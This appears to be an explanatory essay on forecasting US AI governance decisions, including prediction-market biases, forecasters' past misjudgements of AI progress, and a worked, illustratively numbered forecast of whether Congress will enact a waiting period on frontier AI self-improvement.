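An average score from these cases would be misleading. People mostly wrote the questions once a decision was already in the news, so the forecasts tend to cover what happened next. Traders could bet on whether Altman would return but mostly not on whether he would leave, and on the return of Fable 5 but not on its withdrawal. Their record therefore mostly leaves out the initial decisions, which they would probably have forecast least accurately.

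The opposite bias is just as serious. Eight of the nine rows in the table of federal decisions describe something that happened, because people remember events better than non-events. A forecaster who gave every proposed AI policy a 90% chance would look very accurate on those eight rows.

Suppose someone had written 50 questions in May 2026 about drastic things the government might do to an AI company, and traders had given each a 2% chance. If exactly one happened, the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of about 0.02. Someone who looked only at the one that happened would see a score of 0.96 and conclude that the traders forecast badly. Without the other 49 questions, nobody can tell whether the traders are good at forecasting rare events.

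A 2% forecast would have been little use as a warning in May. But the price in an open market could have moved during the day or so between Jassy's call and the order, if anyone who knew about the call had traded on it.

Exchanges can open a market well before a decision when a politician has announced a plan. Four days after the 2024 election, Kalshi opened one on whether Trump would repeal or change Biden's AI order, as he had promised to do. *Will Trump take down or change Biden's AI order* (2024) shows $38,220 in trading. Exchanges had no similar promise to prompt a market on whether a popular AI model would be taken off the market.

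Trump or his officials were also involved in all nine cases, so the forecasting errors are probably correlated. It is unclear whether anyone estimated the odds of the September Accord. In June, FutureSearch gave a 27% chance that the government would set up a binding system of licensing or pre-release testing by the end of 2026, but the Accord's commitments are voluntary, so they wouldn't count.

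### Did forecasters expect AI to improve so fast?

Much of AI policy responds to what AI systems can do, so a forecaster who misjudges the technology can misjudge the policy too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects including AI, climate and nuclear war. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved.

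The table gives the probability each group assigned to the AI results that occurred. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
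| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these have average Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the specialists, both much worse than always answering 50%. But the four results aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated AI in general would have missed them all.

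Over all the tournament's resolved questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much of some technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50.

Forecasters had made the same mistake about AI before. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many of them thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50%. The forecasts in the next contest were also too low, though Steinhardt's own were reasonable this time. The 2023 MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution,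 and the MMLU result at the 66th.

People can learn to forecast benchmarks, partly because new scores come out regularly and form a trend. In the institute's tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. No similar rule exists for predicting whether a commerce secretary will ban a particular model.

### Are individuals' choices the main source of error?

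The decision-makers are probably not the main source of uncertainty in forecasts made years ahead, but they may well be in the last few weeks. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster saw a 10% chance that by mid-2026 an AI model would be good enough at hacking to alarm US officials, and a 5% chance that they would then force the company to withdraw it. The forecast for a forced withdrawal would have been 0.5%. Knowing for certain that such a model was coming would have raised it to 5%, without any insight into the officials.

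By early June 2026 the model existed and officials were worried about it. Forecasters still had to predict whether someone would find a way past its safeguards, whom that person would call and what the government would do, and better forecasts of benchmarks wouldn't have helped with any of that.

The change in Trump's AI policy is good evidence that technology affects decisions about AI, because the same president changed course after the technology changed. His earlier orders had mostly removed restrictions on AI companies, so anyone extrapolating from them would have expected more of the same. Reports in May linked the White House's new interest in reviewing models to the hacking abilities of an earlier version of Mythos.

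Trump's decision on the H200 also depended partly on technology. According to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), he concluded that selling it carried less risk because Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, already offered systems with comparable performance. A forecaster who followed Huawei's progress might have done better than one who studied Trump's speeches, though officials often give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds.

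Individuals seem to matter more for which company the government acts against, and when. FutureSearch points out that other companies' models had much the same capability that triggered the order against Fable 5, but only Anthropic received an order. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court. FutureSearch considered politics the most likely explanation (52%), followed by a real worry about foreign access (30%).

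Even so, knowing the officials' motives might not have improved the forecast much. The expected date of Fable 5's return was 9 July under both of those explanations, and 3 July if the order was an honest mistake. The date was much later, 18 September, only if officials were right that the model was too dangerous for anyone to use, and the author gave that explanation an 8% chance.

Altman's dismissal is the clearest case where individuals mattered more than technology. After Reuters reported that a breakthrough in a model called Q* had led to the firing, Manifold's traders doubted that the model was involved. They thought the directors had fired Altman because he was manipulating them to get rid of Helen Toner, a fellow director. Even a perfect forecast of AI progress in 2023 would not have helped anyone predict that quarrel.

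## How should a forecast of an AI governance decision be built and read?

Outsiders could hardly have predicted the quarrel that led to Altman's dismissal, but anyone could have looked up who had the power to dismiss him. A forecast of a decision about AI can start with that kind of fact, which is usually public long before the decision is in the news. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Name everyone who can make the decision and everyone who can block it.
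2. Start from a base rate.
3. Adjust for public commitments, giving more weight to those that would cost more to break.
4. Estimate separately when the decision will come.
5. Allow for the chance that someone reverses it.

A proposal from 30 November 2026 makes a good test because its outcome is still unknown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. One of its five principles is a waiting period, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company couldn't use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to stop AI models from building their own successors without any human understanding or control.

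The forecast also needs an exact question, such as "Will a US federal law require a wait of at least 60 days on 31 December 2028?" Amodei has published principles, not a bill, and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. So whoever writes the question has to decide what counts, including whether to count a law that only allows an agency to impose a wait.

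### Who can pass it, and who can stop it?

A waiting period could come about in several ways, and different people control each one. Amodei, for example, can decide how long Anthropic waits, but not what the law requires.

| Route | Who decides | Who can block or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Congress and the president | 41 senators, the president, the courts |
| State law | A legislature and its governor | The governor, the courts, Congress |
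| Voluntary agreement | Company heads, perhaps with the president | Any company that refuses or leaves |
| One company's policy | Its chief executive and board | The same people |

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. A forecast about any American law, state or federal, should therefore have a higher probability than one about federal law alone.

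Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so with 54 seats Democrats would need six Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives. Senate Democrats could abolish the filibuster by a simple majority, but Trump could still veto their bills, so his consent matters more than anyone else's.

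### A base rate, and what the promises add

Only a few percent of bills introduced in Congress become law, but most of the bills that fail never had the support of a party's leaders. Earlier Congresses' record on AI legislation is a closer comparison. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled. Apparently, neither of the two Congresses since ChatGPT's release has passed a broad bill on the safety of the most advanced models.

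A record of zero out of two doesn't mean the chance is zero. One rough rule for short records adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure, which gives (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 25%, for the next Congress. Adding half of each instead gives 17%. Because the base rate depends this much on the choice of rule, it is only a starting point.

The recent evidence is mixed. Stanton writes that Democratic leaders have joined the calls for an AI bill. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day as Amodei. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, and *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

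Promises, like military preparations, are stronger evidence when they are rarely bluffs. Suppose nine in ten politicians who will pass a bill promise to do so, as do six in ten who won't. A promise would then raise a forecast from 50% to 60%. If breaking the promise would end a politician's career, perhaps only one in ten of those who won't pass the bill would make it, and it would raise the forecast from 50% to 90%.

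Voters might punish Democratic leaders for passing no AI law at all, but would hardly punish them for passing one without a waiting period, so the leaders' promises are weak evidence about that clause. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI's statement doesn't mention a waiting period either. *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* (Landers, 2026) reports that Trump has promised both to use his veto and to work across the aisle. Those promises are almost no evidence of what he will do with this bill, because he could claim to have kept his word whatever he did.

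Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. It is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). The delay will slow Anthropic by less than six weeks because other research continues, and Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning, so investors don't seem to have expected a large cost.

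Anthropic could easily abandon the 14-day wait. Amodei says the company is adopting it "as an experiment", and a company can end an experiment without breaking its word. Häggström (2026) quotes and ridicules the passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, which makes it harder to break the commitment quietly, but neither the commitment nor the evaluators' presence binds Congress.

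### From five guesses to one number

All the probabilities in this table are illustrative, and each assumes that everything in the rows above it has happened.

| Step | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| Congress passes a broad bill on the safety of advanced AI in 2027 or 2028 | 40% |
| The bill includes a wait of at least 60 days | 25% |
| Trump signs it, or Congress overrides his veto | 50% |
| The wait takes effect by 31 December 2028 | 60% |
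| No court or later law has suspended it by then | 90% |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 2.7%. Raising the 25% base rate to 40% in the top row assumes that the election result and the calls for limits are, together, twice as likely before a successful bill as before a failed one.

Trump gets a 50% chance of signing, even though he has dismissed calls for regulation, because the bill will probably reach him only if several Republican senators have voted for it. They would be much more likely to do that if he had signalled his support. A forecaster who ignored this and gave him a 15% chance of signing would count his opposition twice, in the Senate vote and in his own decision, and get an answer of 0.8%.

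The table gives a 5% chance that the law is signed in time, but some laws signed late in 2028 wouldn't take effect by the deadline. The hazard rate also wouldn't be steady. It might jump after an AI accident, or when Congress takes up its annual defence bill, to which members often attach other measures.

Timing also affects whether the law would achieve anything. Lifland projects that a 60–90 day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, but assumes that the wait starts in January 2027, the month the new Congress meets. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate a delay of about four months to superintelligence. The two estimates agree partly because both use a model from Lifland's group. If AI progresses as fast as that model predicts, a wait that began in late 2028 might come too late to slow anything.

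Readers should check how much the 2.7% depends on the guesses behind it. Raising the five rows to 50%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 95% gives 8%, and lowering them to 30%, 15%, 30%, 50% and 85% gives 0.6%. The law looks unlikely either way, but the guesses are too rough to justify the decimal place in 2.7%. The second row should be the easiest to improve, because Senate Democrats are already preparing an AI bill, and once they publish it readers can check whether it includes a wait.

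### What if the president changes?

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from being elected again. A forecast that runs past that date has to average over the people who might hold the office:

P(outcome) = Σ P(person holds office) × P(outcome if that person does)

Naming possible presidents this far ahead would be mostly guesswork, so it is easier to group them by party and attitude. Suppose the question is whether the next president will sign a 60-day waiting period by the end of 2030, if Trump hasn't already. These probabilities are also illustrative.

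| Next president | Chance of taking office | Chance of signing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat who favours limits on AI | 35% | 30% | 10.5% |
| Democrat who doesn't | 20% | 8% | 1.6% |
| Republican who favours limits on AI | 15% | 20% | 3.0% |
| Republican who doesn't | 30% | 3% | 0.9% |

The products add up to 16%. Including the 5% chance that Trump signs first, the chance of a signature by the end of 2030 is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.16, or about 20%. Someone who assumed that the next president would be just like Trump, with the same 5% chance of signing, would have said about 10%.

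The 16% forecast is an average across four possible presidents, none of whom has a 16% chance of signing. Once the winner of the 2028 election is known, the forecast should move to somewhere between 3% and 30%, and a big move wouldn't mean the 16% forecast was wrong.

The columns can also affect each other. A serious AI accident in 2028 would probably help candidates who favour limits, and it would make any president more likely to sign. A careful forecaster would fill in the table twice, with and without an accident, and average the results. Forecasts that end before January 2029 also need a small allowance for a change of president, since JD Vance would take over if Trump left office early.

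A new president can revoke an executive order alone, as Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025, but repealing a law takes a vote in Congress. So the chance that an order is still in force should drop sharply when the presidency changes hands, much more than it would for a law.

### Ten forecasts about one person

Suppose a company is watching ten possible decisions by the same president, each with a 30% chance of happening. On average, three would happen. If the decisions are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

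But they may all depend on the president's general disposition, which outsiders can't observe. Suppose there is an even chance that this disposition makes each decision 50% likely or 10% likely. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that none happens is now

0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

| | Independent | Shared disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of none | 3% | 17% |
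| Chance of six or more | 5% | 19% |

A company that prepared for about three decisions would be badly wrong far more often than the separate forecasts suggest. It should also revise its forecasts once it knows whether the first decision happened. If it did, the chance of each of the others rises from 30% to 43%, and if not, it falls to 24%.

The same mistake is easy to make with Amodei's five principles. If each had, say, a 10% chance of becoming federal law, the chance that at least one would is 41% if they are independent, but 10% if they are all in one bill that passes or fails as a whole.

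Adding more proposals that need the same person's signature does little to spread the risk. A campaign group that divides its effort between Congress, a state legislature and company boards is better protected than one that makes ten requests to the White House, although one AI accident could still change minds in all three places at once.

### Questions that begin with "if"

Policymakers often want to know what will follow from a decision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under different diplomatic scenarios. In a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts produced such questions about AI risk by drawing up "conditional trees".

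A conditional question needs a deadline for the condition, a later deadline for the outcome and a clear test for each. It also needs a twin with the opposite condition, or readers can't tell whether the condition makes any difference. For example:

- If Trump signs a waiting period into law by the end of 2027, will China announce a similar limit by the end of 2028?
- If he doesn't sign one by then, will China announce such a limit by the end of 2028?

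Suppose forecasters give a Chinese limit a 39% chance if Trump signs and a 9% chance if he doesn't. He might sign because Chinese officials have privately told him that they are planning a limit anyway, so the difference doesn't show that his signature would make a limit four times as likely.

For illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance that secret talks are going well. If they are, China has a 50% chance of adopting a limit and Trump has a 60% chance of signing. If they aren't, each has a 5% chance. China is then 39% likely to adopt a limit if Trump signs and 9% likely if he doesn't. The gap arises because signing is evidence that the talks are going well, even though it has no effect on China.

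*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, argues that conditional markets estimate P(A | B), the chance of A once someone has observed B, but a person choosing whether to do B needs P(A | do(B)), the chance of A if someone makes B happen. One example is a market on the risk of nuclear war if Trump sends the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces shooting at each other, and also that a president who gave such an order might be in the mood to take other risks.

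Robin Hanson, the economist who invented futarchy, the use of such markets to choose policies, thinks the problem is avoidable. He argues in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises when new information can influence the decision after traders have set the price. He suggests letting people with inside information trade and announcing the time of the decision just beforehand. *Decision Selection Bias* also suggests rejecting at random about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass.

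These remedies might work for a company that agreed to them. But a president is very unlikely to reject bills at random, and letting officials with secret knowledge trade would bring back the problems of insider trading.

Astral Codex Ten suggests a different remedy, having traders predict what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision. In its example, markets are used to compare how the two parties would affect economic growth, and the country might strike oil before the election. The Democrats' policies add 3 percentage points, but ordinary conditional prices show a gap of only 1.4, because an oil strike would help both the economy and the Republicans' chances. The extra markets recover the full 3 points because everyone will know about the oil by election day. They wouldn't correct for secret talks that only the president's circle knew about.

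Forecasters can also answer the causal question directly. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes separate tools for "what happens if the world turns out this way" and for choices that the user controls. But nobody can fully check a causal forecast, because Trump will either sign or not, and the results of the other choice will never be observed.

Ordinary conditional forecasts are still useful to people who have no say in the decision. A chip company planning its sales after Trump signs doesn't need to know why Chinese limits have become more likely, but an adviser deciding whether to urge him to sign does.

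### Are such forecasts too weak to use?

One objection to such forecasts is that nobody can act on them. Asterisk points out that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions, and suggests that a policymaker choosing an AI regulation would probably learn little from the existing markets on AI. Astral Codex Ten questions whether probabilities matter much, since even an official who cares about an event might change plans only slightly on learning that its chance is 40% rather than 20%.

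The sceptic is right that a change in the forecast would not affect many decisions. If preparing for an event costs C and saves L when the event happens, it is worth preparing only when the probability is above C / L. Moving the forecast from 20% to 40% makes no difference to that choice if C / L is 10% or 60%.

But a small improvement on the base rate can be worth a lot if it moves a rule's probability across the threshold for acting. Suppose a company faces 100 possible AI rules, each with a 10% chance of becoming law. Preparing for a rule costs $2 million and saves $15 million if the rule becomes law, so preparing is worthwhile only when the chance is above about 13%. A company that knows only the base rate therefore prepares for none of the rules and expects to lose $150 million on the ten that become law.

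If a forecaster can sort the rules into 25 with a 25% chance each and 75 with a 5% chance each, the Brier score improves only slightly, from 0.090 to 0.083, but the company's expected total cost falls by 29%, to about $106 million. The company spends $50 million preparing for the 25 likelier rules and expects to lose about $56 million on the others.

Forecasts are useful in this example because the threshold lies between 5% and 25%. If preparing for each rule cost $4 million, the threshold would be 27%, and the company could ignore the forecasts and be no worse off. So before making a forecast, it helps to find out what the user might do differently because of it. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar point at a conference in June, arguing that researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about rather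 than with the academic literature.

### When to stop refining the number

A forecaster can stop once the probability is clearly on one side of the threshold. Further work is also wasted if the decision-maker hasn't decided and no new information is likely to come out before the plan is due.

In those cases it is usually better to prepare for several outcomes, especially if one cheap measure helps with most of them. A business that relied on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had almost no warning before the government's order took the model offline. A contract with a second supplier would have protected that business without any forecast, and would also have helped in an ordinary technical failure.

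The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* acknowledges, though, that preparing for everything is impossible. It cites Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's proposal to imagine a few different futures and then forecast questions whose answers would give early signs of which one is coming. For the waiting period, those questions might include whether the Senate Democrats' bill contains one, whether a Republican senator sponsors it and whether the White House threatens a veto.

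Leicht expects the government to try to slow AI in some form in the near future, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one. People who agree should probably draft a federal bill, a state bill and an executive order now, rather than spend another month deciding whether the chance of a federal law is 3% or 5%.

Refining the probability makes more sense when a choice is expensive, hard to reverse and impossible to hedge. For example, an AI company may be deciding whether to build a data centre that would be profitable only without a waiting period. It can't build half the data centre while it waits to find out. If the plausible probabilities fall on both sides of the threshold at which the company would build, refining the estimate by even a few percentage points could be worth weeks of work.
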